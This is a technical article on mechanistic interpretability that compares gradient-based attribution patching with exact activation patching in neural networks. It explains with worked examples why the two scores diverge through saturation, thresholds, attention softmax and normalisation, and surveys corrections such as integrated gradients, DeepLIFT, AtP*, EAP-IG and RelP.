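# When local sensitivity and intervention effects diverge in neural networks

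## What gradients and interventions measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Much of the work begins by identifying which internal units matter for an output, such as those that make a language model answer "Rome" and not "Paris". Researchers score the units in two main ways. One is to compute a gradient, the rate at which the output would change if one unit's value changed by a tiny amount. The other is to intervene by overwriting the unit's value, rerunning the rest of the network and recording what happens to the output. The two scores often rank the same units differently. Sometimes this is because the gradient poorly approximates the effect of the intervention. In other cases the two scores measure different things, so a better approximation would not make them agree.

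### Components and the metric

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's embedding (a learned vector for the token itself) and everything that earlier layers have added.

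Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weighted mixture of what the streams hold there and at earlier positions, then adds the result to that position's stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, using simple units called neurons. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, which are raw scores for each possible next token. The additions are linear, but the attention weights, the neurons and the rescaling of the stream before each layer are nonlinear, and a gradient can mislead there.

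Such a network can be drawn as a graph. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) use heads and MLP layers as nodes and draw an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 edges when drawn this way. Finer graphs have a node for each neuron. Here, a "component" is any part of the network, of any size, whose value a researcher can read and replace. A component's activation is the value, usually a vector, that it takes on a given input.

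Scoring components requires a metric, M, that expresses the behaviour under study as a single number. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", M could be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Taking the difference cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the network's general tendency to name a city.

### Replacing an activation

Activation patching needs a pair of inputs that differ in one controlled respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the Colosseum prompt as the clean input and "The Louvre is in" as the counterfactual. The experimenter runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. The network recomputes every later component using the overwritten value. The experimenter records M, restores the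 component and repeats the process for the next one.

Write a for the original activation and a + d for its replacement, so that d is the displacement. The patch effect is

M(a + d) − M(a),

where M now stands for the metric as a function of this one activation, with the input and everything outside the component's downstream influence unchanged.

The choice of pair decides what the experiment can find. With the Louvre as the source, patching picks out components that deal with which landmark the sentence names. With an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence as the source, it picks out components that deal with the language of the prompt, and the machinery for recalling the city may not show up at all. (Patching a clean value into the counterfactual run is a different experiment again, and need not give the mirror image of the same result.)

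Ablation is related to patching but cruder, and aims to remove a component's information altogether. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) formally defines three common methods. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, so d = −a. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over some set of inputs. Resample ablation sets it to the component's value on another input drawn at random from the task. Some researchers, including Heimersheim and Nanda, also use "resample ablation" for patching in the value from a matched counterfactual prompt. The same formula covers all of these interventions, with only d changing.

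The measured effect of an intervention depends on what replaces the original activation. Zero is not an especially neutral replacement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes about its own use of zero ablation. Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on a task where the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. They ranked the components under zero, mean and resample ablation, and compared each ranking with the one from matched counterfactual inputs. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation but only 0.59 for zero ablation. A gradient can therefore be compared with a different intervention effect for each choice of replacement.

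### The gradient and the estimate built from it

The gradient of M at a, written ∇M(a), is the component's local sensitivity. It contains one slope for each number in the activation, which measures how fast M changes as that number changes and the others in the activation stay fixed. Later components respond to this tiny change just as they respond to a patch, so the slope includes the effects along every path from the component to the output. Backpropagation computes this gradient. Training neural networks uses the same algorithm to take derivatives with respect to the learned weights, but here the derivative is with respect to an activation on one particular input.

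A slope is a rate and a patch effect is an amount, so the two are not yet comparable. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, bridged the gap in the obvious way, by multiplying the slope by the distance travelled. Attribution patching estimates the patch effect as

∇M(a) · d,

where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the results". The estimate treats the whole of the network after the component as if it were a straight line through the starting point.

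How good is that? There is an exact answer, which *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) writes out in the course of a study of how steering a model's activations affects its refusals:

M(a + d) − M(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + td) · d dt.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point a + td moves along the straight line from the original activation to its replacement. This line is the patch path. The integral averages the gradient over it. The patch effect is therefore the average gradient along the patch path, multiplied by d, and attribution patching differs from it in one respect only: it uses the gradient at the start of the path in place of the average. (The identity is the fundamental theorem of calculus. It needs M to have no jumps along the path, which the usual neuron functions satisfy even where they have corners. The method known as integrated gradients approximates the average by sampling points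 on a path.)

The estimate is exact if and only if the average slope in the direction of d equals the starting slope. This is always true when M is linear along the path, because the slope never changes. For example, suppose M(a) = 3a + 1 and a replacement moves a from 2 to 5. The slope and the displacement are both 3, so the estimated change is 9, which matches the metric's actual change from 7 to 16.

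Linearity is sufficient but not necessary for a gradient estimate to match the effect of a patch. For example, the function a + a² − a³ has slope 1 at zero and rises by exactly 1 between 0 and 1, although it curves in between. A correct estimate for one patch therefore doesn't prove that the network is linear there.

Now take a curved metric, M(a) = a², whose slope at any point is 2a, and patch it from several starting points.

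| Start | Replacement | Slope at start | Displacement | Estimate | Patch effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | −2 | −12 | −8 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

In the top row, the slope climbs from 2 to 6 along the path. The average slope of 4 times the displacement of 2 gives the true effect of 8. The estimate uses the starting slope of 2 instead, so it gives 4, half the true effect. When the same patch is run backwards, the estimate is too large. The estimate is nonzero for the replacement from −1 to 1, which doesn't change the output, and zero for the replacement from 0 to 2, which does.

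The error is 4 in every row. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the general form for a smooth metric M. The patch effect minus the estimate equals ½ dᵀHd plus a remainder, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M at the starting point, which measures how fast the slope changes. For a², the second derivative is 2 everywhere and the remainder is zero, so the error is d². The true effect varies from row to row. An error of 4 is small relative to an effect of 100 but twice the size of an effect of 2, so a gradient can rank the top few components well and put the ones below in the wrong order.

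Halving the displacement d in the formula halves the estimate and cuts the leading error to a quarter. This fits Nanda's experience that attribution patching works decently on "small" activations, such as the output of one head, and badly on "big" ones, such as the entire residual stream.

### A bad estimate or a different question

Every divergence in the table is an approximation error. Both numbers refer to the same component, metric, starting input and replacement, but one is a bad estimate of the other. A more accurate method would eliminate the difference.

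Many published comparisons set a gradient with respect to one variable against an intervention on another. Suppose two components each multiply an input of 1 by a single weight, which is 0.1 in one and 10 in the other, and M is the sum of their outputs. The derivative of M with respect to either weight is 1, but deleting the first component lowers M by 0.1 and deleting the second lowers it by 10. The weight gradients are equal and the ablation effects differ a hundredfold, even though M is linear and no approximation has failed. Attribution patching predicts both ablation effects exactly, because it multiplies the slope with respect to each activation, which is 1, by the change in that activation, which is −0.1 or −10.

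In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared gradients with intervention effects in small transformers, each with four layers of four heads. Ye trained them to reverse or sort lists of integers, then tested them on lists longer than any in training. For each of the 20 components (16 heads and four MLP layers), Ye measured the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the component's weights, adjusted for the number of weights, and the fall in accuracy when the component's output was replaced with its mean. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.72 on reversal and 0.27 on sorting, and in one sorting network it was −0.18. Zero ablation gave similar results.

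Ye presents this as a failure of gradient attribution to track causal importance. This is a fair criticism of a common pruning rule that treats components with small weight gradients as expendable, and Ye says plainly that the score measures sensitivity to changes in parameters. The result is much weaker evidence about attribution patching, because the two scores use different variables (weights and activations) and different metrics (loss and accuracy), and the gradient score includes no displacement. Ye attributes the low correlation on sorting to several heads being able to stand in for one another. That may be right, but the correlation alone cannot distinguish this explanation from the mismatch between the scores.

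The same confusion has a longer history in work on input features, the variables fed into a network rather than the components inside it. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on data in which the outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise. The plain gradient for X₂ was near 1 whatever the value of X₂, because the outcome rises by one unit per unit of X₂. But X₂ averages 2 in these data, so its average contribution is 2 relative to a baseline of zero and 0 relative to its own mean. All three answers are correct, and Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, and less because some explanations are better than others. Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024), in *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?*, separate sensitivity from importance more sharply.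 A gradient measures sensitivity by definition, but their experiments give reason to doubt that sensitivity amounts to importance.

The effects of two interventions can also diverge, with no gradient involved. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses an idealised network in which each component adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a level that depends on the input, and a linear function computes the decision score. Patching a component from input A into input B shifts the score in proportion to the difference between its levels on the two inputs. Deleting it from the weights shifts the score in proportion to its level on B alone. A component at level 5 on both inputs therefore has no patch effect but a large ablation effect, while one at level 3 on A and 0 on B has a patch effect but no ablation effect. Khemais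 proves that neither quantity bounds the other.

Before interpreting a disagreement between the two scores, it helps to check whether they share a variable, a metric, a starting input and a replacement value. If they do, the gap is approximation error, and an exact patch will resolve it. If they do not, the gap could persist even in a linear network, and refining the gradient will not remove it.

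### Why anyone uses the estimate

Exact patching gives the true patch effect, but it needs a separate run of the network for each component on each pair of inputs. The advantage of attribution patching is that it takes less computation. For each pair, it needs two forward passes (ordinary runs, one on each input, to get the activations) and one backward pass, which gives the gradient for every component at once. Each estimate then takes a multiplication and a sum.

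Nanda estimated how much compute attribution patching saves in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 25 heads each. On a 100-token prompt, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass needs about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four, a 30,000-fold reduction. Patching each neuron at each position would take far more runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron positions for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model from 2022.

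Hardware and batching have since made exhaustive patching feasible in some cases, but it is still slow. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) timed it against attribution patching on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. On one prompt, attribution patching took about 0.29 seconds per layer, while patching every neuron in the layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task. If the model's other layers take about as long, covering all 42 on 100 prompts would take two and a half to six days with exhaustive patching and about twenty minutes with attribution patching.

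Few people who use the estimates treat them as final. Nanda offered attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and suggested checking the highest-scoring components with real patches. Kramár and colleagues build on that idea by sorting the components by estimated effect and patching them one by one from the top. With this procedure, underestimates are much more harmful than overestimates. An estimate that is far too high wastes one run, and the exact patch corrects it. But a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero goes to the bottom of a list that may be billions of entries long, and the checking stops before reaching it.

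## Saturation and thresholds

A gradient estimate can be close to zero for a component that matters a great deal. This happens when the metric is flat around the starting activation and changes only further along the patch path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example, built from one ReLU (rectified linear unit), a neuron function that returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

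f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function has saturated and its slope is zero, so the gradient estimate is zero for every replacement. Yet replacing x with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

A neuron that is still below its threshold produces the same error. ReLU(x − 3) and its slope are both zero at x = 2, but patching x to 5 raises the output to 2. Here the input has not yet had any effect, whereas in the first example it had already had its full effect. The gradient is zero in both cases, as it would be for an input that the network ignores.

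Many language models, including GPT-2, use a smooth relative of the ReLU called the GELU. Its slope is rarely exactly zero, but this does little to improve gradient estimates. At an input of −4, the slope is about −0.0005. If a patch changes the input from −4 to 2, the gradient estimate of the change in output is −0.003 and the true change is +1.95, so the estimate is wrong in both sign and size.

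### Attention weights

Attention heads saturate too. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can read from. The dot product of the query with a key, after rescaling, is that position's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With two positions, whose scores are s and 0, the weight on the first is

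w = eˢ / (eˢ + 1) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

This is the sigmoid function, and its slope is w(1 − w), which is near zero when the weight w is near 0 or 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that the same curve applies with any number of positions if only one key changes.

The error in a gradient estimate can depend on the direction of the patch. Suppose a patch moves the score from 6 to −2, so that the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.020, about a fortieth of the true change. For the reverse patch, from −2 to 6, the slope at the start is 0.105, which gives an estimate of +0.840 against a true change of +0.878.

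The estimate in the reverse direction is accurate partly by luck. Between −2 and 6, the slope rises to 0.25 and then falls almost to zero, and its average happens to be close to its starting value. If the patch ended at a score of 0, the estimate would be 0.210 and the true change 0.381. If it ended at 10, the estimate would be 1.260 and the true change 0.881.

### Steep at the start

The patch to 10 shows the opposite error. The gradient overstates the effect when a curve is steep at the start and then flattens. For a patch that moves the score from 0 to 6, for example, the gradient predicts an increase of 1.5, which would take the attention weight from 0.5 to 2.0, although no attention weight can exceed 1.

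| Function | Start | Replacement | Slope at start | Estimate | Patch effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 3) | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU(x − 3) | 5 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Sigmoid | 6 | −2 | 0.0025 | −0.020 | −0.878 |
| Sigmoid | −2 | 6 | 0.105 | 0.840 | 0.878 |
| Sigmoid | 0 | 6 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.498 |

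Thresholds can make the overestimate arbitrarily large. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU that switches on at x = 10. At x = 9.9, the estimated effect of setting x to zero is 0, which is correct. At x = 10.1, the estimate jumps to −10.1, but the true effect is only −0.1 because the neuron's output falls from 0.1 to 0.

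An occasional overestimate wastes only one patch, but Kramár and colleagues note that when the number of patches is fixed, many overestimates can push components with real effects too far down the list to be checked.

### Flatness in the metric and in normalisation

The gradient estimate can fail even when the component itself is far from any flat region, because a later step, sometimes the metric, is flat. Suppose that only two next tokens are plausible and the right one leads by 7 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.999. A patch that cuts the lead by 10 lowers the log probability of the right token by 3.05, but the gradient estimate predicts a fall of only 0.009. If the metric is instead the difference between the two logits, the estimate is −10, which is exact. However, a logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks, and Kramár and colleagues warn that this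 choice may mean little when several continuations are reasonable.

An extreme case is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Plain attribution patching would therefore give every component a score of zero, so it cannot use this metric, as Hanna and colleagues observe.

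Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before each layer. Changing the stream's length but not its direction leaves the normalised result unchanged, so the derivative along the stream's own direction is zero. If a stream of (1, 0) is replaced with (0, 1), and the normalisation only rescales to unit length, the true change in the result is (−1, 1). The linear estimate is (0, 1), which includes the new content but omits the removal of the old.

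This helps explain why normalisation made Nanda's estimates so inaccurate for whole-stream patches near the last layer, which Nanda had expected to be easy to estimate. Nanda suggests treating the rescaling factor as a constant when taking the gradient. In the example, this gives exactly (−1, 1) because the two streams have the same length. It would be a poor choice if the model used the rescaling to compute something.

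### Averaging the gradient

Integrated gradients is the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. They designed it for input features, such as the pixels of an image. It requires a baseline, x′, which stands for the absence of whatever the researcher wants to explain. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where F is the network's output. In words, the method averages the feature's slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance that the feature moved. The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to F(x) − F(x′), the whole change in the output.

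The slope of f is 1 over the first half of the line from the baseline of 0 to the input of 2, and 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the whole change in f. For ReLU(x − 3) between 2 and 5, the slope is 0 over the first third of the line and 1 over the rest, so the score is ⅔ × 3 = 2, which again equals the whole change.

The score of x depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5, the score is 0, because f is already 1 there. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. For text, they used an all-zero embedding, which corresponds to no real token. For activation patching, the baseline has to be the replacement activation, because any other baseline gives the effect of a different intervention. A baseline of zero, for instance, gives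 the effect of zero ablation.

In practice, a sum over a limited number of points approximates the integral. When the attention score is patched from 6 to −2, the true change is −0.878. A single gradient gives −0.020, five evenly spaced points (the last at the starting score) give −0.779, and twenty give −0.857. A sharper transition needs more points. If the score moves from 60 to −20, four of the five points land where the sigmoid is flat, and the estimate is −0.28 for a true change of −1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 on a strongly nonlinear translation model. They advise checking whether the attributions add up to the change in output, and adding points if they do not.

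For a single component, this check defeats the purpose of estimating the patch effect, because it requires the metric's value after the replacement, which already gives the exact effect. An exact patch takes one forward pass, whereas integrated gradients takes a forward and a backward pass at every point. According to Zhang and Wang, running integrated gradients separately for each head, with ten points per head, takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more. The extra computation provides a breakdown of the effect among the parts of the component, such as the neurons in a layer.

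Sharing one path among many components saves computation, but the components then all move at once, so the result no longer estimates the effect of moving one alone. For min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both, setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has a patch effect of −1. Along the shared path, x₁ is always the smaller input, and the output responds only to the smaller, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case, comparing it with a method from economics that gives each input ½, and call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". That may be true when the aim is to divide up the total, but a score of zero is wrong as an estimate of the patch effect of x₂, and adding more points along the path won't change it.

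### Finite differences

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, handles flat regions without sampling a path. It runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, which serves as a baseline, and records how much each unit's value differs between the two runs. At each nonlinearity, it replaces the slope with the difference in the unit's output divided by the difference in its input. It then multiplies these ratios backwards through the network, as backpropagation multiplies slopes.

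Here is how it works on f, with an input of 2 and a reference of 0:

- The inner sum, 1 − x, is −1 on the input and 1 on the reference, a difference of −2.
- The ReLU's output is 0 on the input and 1 on the reference, a difference of −1. Its ratio is therefore −1 / −2 = 0.5, where the slope was 0.
- The two subtractions contribute factors of −1 each, so the overall ratio is 0.5.
- Multiplying by the difference in x, which is 2, gives a contribution of 1.

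DeepLIFT also removes the jump at a threshold. For the ReLU that switches on at 10, an input of 10.1 gets a contribution of 0.1. DeepLIFT computes these contributions in a single backward pass, after the network has run on both the input and the reference.

Shrikumar and colleagues observed the threshold problem in a network trained on simulated DNA to detect two motifs, short patterns to which regulatory proteins bind. When they multiplied each input by its gradient, a motif's importance score jumped once its match to the known pattern reached a certain strength, and hardly grew for stronger matches. As a result, some weak matches scored far too high. Scores from DeepLIFT and integrated gradients rose more gradually. On a network that classified handwritten digits, however, integrated gradients did about as well as the gradient times the input, which the researchers took as a sign that saturation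 and thresholds are uncommon on those data. How much flat regions distort the scores depends on the network and its inputs, and can't be determined from the algebra alone.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT's scores depend on how a network is wired as well as on what it computes. Slopes obey the chain rule exactly, so it makes no difference how one divides a computation into steps. Ratios of finite differences don't in general. Two networks of theirs illustrate the problem:

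p(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

q(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

Networks p and q give the same output for every input. With x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a reference of zero, DeepLIFT's basic rule assigns contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in p, but 2 and −1 in q. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both. This consistency is an advantage, but it doesn't make the scores accurate for single-input interventions. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting x₂ to zero raises it by 1. Neither method gives both of these effects in either network, because both methods divide up the output change that occurs when the two inputs change together.

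DeepLIFT's basic rule also fails on min(1, 3), where it gives all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates the positive and negative contributions to each neuron and averages the effect of adding them in either order. This gives each input ½. They caution that RevealCancel can also credit noise that falls below a threshold. In their DNA network, using the basic rule in the early layers filtered out more of this noise.

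### Recomputing the attention weights

A remedy that needs less compute is to take the plain gradient at a point after the nonlinearity. Kramár and colleagues do this by scoring each neuron's output rather than its input. Overwriting either has the same effect on the rest of the network, but the gradient with respect to the output doesn't pass through the GELU. In the earlier example, the displacement becomes the full +1.95, and the approximation linearises only the computation after the neuron.

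Queries and keys need more work, because each affects a whole set of attention weights. The method of Kramár and colleagues, AtP\*, includes a correction for them. For a query it goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the counterfactual input and save the queries.
2. Run it on the clean input and save the keys and the attention weights. A backward pass then gives the gradient of the metric with respect to each attention weight.
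3. Combine the counterfactual query with the clean keys, and apply the softmax to get the weights that an exact patch would produce.
4. Subtract the clean weights from these, multiply each difference by its gradient, and add up the results.

The estimate is (w_patched − w_clean) · ∂M/∂w. If the metric were three times the weight in the two-position example, the estimate would be 3 × −0.878 = −2.63, which is the exact effect. Plain attribution patching would give −0.06.

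Keys are harder to correct than queries because every later position may attend to them. A prompt of T tokens has T keys, each key may affect the attention of up to T queries, and each query has up to T weights, so recomputing all the weights for every key takes on the order of T³ operations. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the order of T² by using the fact that changing one score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another. If three weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a patch raises the first score by 1.39, the sigmoid gives a new first weight of 0.8. The other two must share the remaining 0.2 in the ratio 3 to 2, so they become 0.12 and 0.08. The corrections for all queries and keys together need less computation than two forward passes.

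They tested the correction on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, using a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and a counterfactual about Beijing. Plain attribution patching ranked many important components far too low. Many of these were queries and keys whose patches sharply changed an attention weight, as expected if saturation caused the errors. The correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking. They compared only ranks, so the test does not measure how close the corrected estimates are to the true effects in size.

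AtP\* recomputes only the softmax that the patched query or key feeds directly, and it still approximates everything later as linear. If a patch to an early head moves the score in a later head from 6 to −2, the estimate still misses the patch's effect through that later head. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises in this later part of the network. They compared the curvature of individual neuron functions with the curvature of the whole network's response and found almost no correlation (0.04). This is good evidence against corrections that rely on a neuron's own curvature, but weaker evidence against AtP\*, which recomputes a softmax exactly and which they left out of their accuracy comparison.

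AtP\* may miss some effects, so Kramár and colleagues pair it with a statistical check. They patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with that of the subsets that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on how large a missed effect could be. The check assumes that effects roughly add up when several components change together.

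### Saturation in circuit discovery

A circuit is a small part of a network's graph that is supposed to account for a behaviour. Researchers often find circuits with edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores each edge by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient with respect to the receiving component's input. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a locally flat loss at the clean input as a known failure mode of EAP, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives the same warning.

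Hanna and colleagues introduced the usual remedy, EAP-IG. It blends the token embeddings of the clean and counterfactual prompts in five proportions, runs the network on each blend, and averages the gradients. Five forward and backward passes are enough to score every edge. The method also makes KL divergence usable as a metric, because the gradient of the KL divergence is no longer zero once the input has moved away from the clean prompt. But the blends change everything in the network together, so the gradients are not averaged along the path that patching a single edge would follow, and the method can miss an edge in the same way as x₂ in min(x₁, x₂).

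Hanna and colleagues tested whether the method's circuits were faithful by keeping the selected edges, giving every other edge its counterfactual value, and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. On GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, although circuits built from exact patch effects were sometimes more faithful than either. A variant by Marks and colleagues, which interpolates the components' outputs instead of the embeddings, was slower and performed about as well.

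Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that EAP-IG still suffers from saturation. They examined an edge in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must name the person who receives an object. For example, if Amy and Laura get a snack and Laura decides to give it away, the model should name Amy. Along the straight path, the gradient was close to zero for the first and last fifths. Their method, EAP-GP, bends the path to avoid such stretches. Each step moves the activation one unit in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the counterfactual activation in place. After five steps, the method averages the gradients of the loss at the points visited and multiplies the average by the original displacement.

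However, a flat stretch should contribute nothing to the score, because the output doesn't change there. On f, leaving out the flat half of the path would raise the score from 1 to 2, twice the true change. Flat stretches cause errors when the path has so few points that too few fall on the steep part, and adding points would fix that. EAP-GP also gives up completeness. On a curved path, each gradient must be multiplied by the step taken at that point, but EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line displacement. Its update rule also doesn't ensure that the last point is the counterfactual activation.

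Even so, EAP-GP found better circuits. With 97.5% of the edges removed, its circuit recovered 80.1% of the model's performance on the task with Amy and Laura, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. EAP-GP was also clearly better on subject-verb agreement and on naming a word's category. On some other tasks the gains were small, such as completing a range of years, where the three scores were 99.8%, 97.6% and 96.3%. EAP-GP took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG, and using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradients become unstable near the counterfactual end of the path, and that selecting edges by the size of their scores can include some that hurt performance. The integrated gradients estimate, by contrast, converges on the true change along its path as the number of points grows. EAP-GP is therefore better seen as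 a heuristic for choosing edges than as a more accurate estimate of their patch effects.

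## Measured error of gradient estimates in language models

Flat regions and thresholds can make a gradient estimate arbitrarily bad, but they may rarely matter in a trained network. Researchers check how often the estimates are wrong in practice by computing the exact effects of patching the same components and comparing the two sets of scores. Agreement has ranged from almost perfect to almost none, depending on the model and the type of component.

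### Agreement with exact patches

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced edge attribution patching in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and made an early comparison of its estimates with exact patch effects, using the edges of a small transformer that completes Python docstrings. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

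The slope is low because the estimates agree poorly with the true effects, not because they are generally too large. The slope of a best-fit line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio must be about 1.02, which means the estimates were about as spread out as the true effects. The estimates did overstate the effects of a few outlying edges. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activations for these edges towards their counterfactual values, the metric changed quickly at first and then more slowly.

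The estimates were inaccurate but still good at finding circuits. On two of three tasks, they were better than ACDC, a slower method that uses exact patches, at distinguishing the edges of known circuits from other edges. Researchers had worked out these circuits by hand. Estimates can do well on this test if they are larger for the circuit's edges than for other edges, even when their sizes are wrong.

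*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient estimates with exact intervention effects in eight models. It used 100 prompt pairs from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model must name the person who receives an object. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.979 for attention layer outputs but only 0.195 for MLP layer outputs. The estimate was especially poor for the first MLP layer, which works as an extension of the token embedding. GPT-2 small has only twelve MLP layers, so a large error in one can greatly lower the correlation.

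Their own method, RelP, keeps the displacement but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a score backwards through a network using a fixed rule for each type of layer. In GPT-2, this amounts to two changes to backpropagation:

- RelP treats the rescaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, as Nanda had suggested.
- The GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x. RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant, so the slope of the GELU becomes Φ(x).

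These changes raised the correlation for MLP outputs in GPT-2 small to 0.992. Each cell below gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP, rounded to two decimal places.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
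| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP can be more accurate than the gradient for a large patch but less accurate for a small one. At an input of −0.75, the GELU is near the bottom of a shallow dip and its slope is about 0.001, which RelP replaces with Φ(−0.75), or about 0.227. For a patch from −0.75 to 2, the true change in output is 2.12, while the gradient estimate is 0.002 and RelP's is 0.62. For a very small patch at the same point, the gradient is right and RelP is far too high. RelP also doesn't help when a neuron is well below its threshold, because Φ(−4) is only about 0.00003. Its success therefore depends on the patches that researchers typically make. Correlation is also a lenient test, since estimates that were all ten times too large would still have a correlation of 1 with the true changes.

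Both methods give weak results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison. The models also differ in design and training, so these results don't establish that estimates get worse with size.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found an even sharper contrast between GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two robot-control models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text, then restored the original activation at one layer at a time and measured how the error in the predicted movement changed. The correlation between the gradient estimates and the exact effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5.

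With reversed directions, the estimates for four layers of π0.5 had the wrong sign. They were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinearities build up between the early layers and the output, or that reversed directions push some layers across a threshold, but they tested neither idea. The squared-error metric is itself curved, but it is the same for both models, so it cannot alone explain the difference between them.

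### Deriving the error

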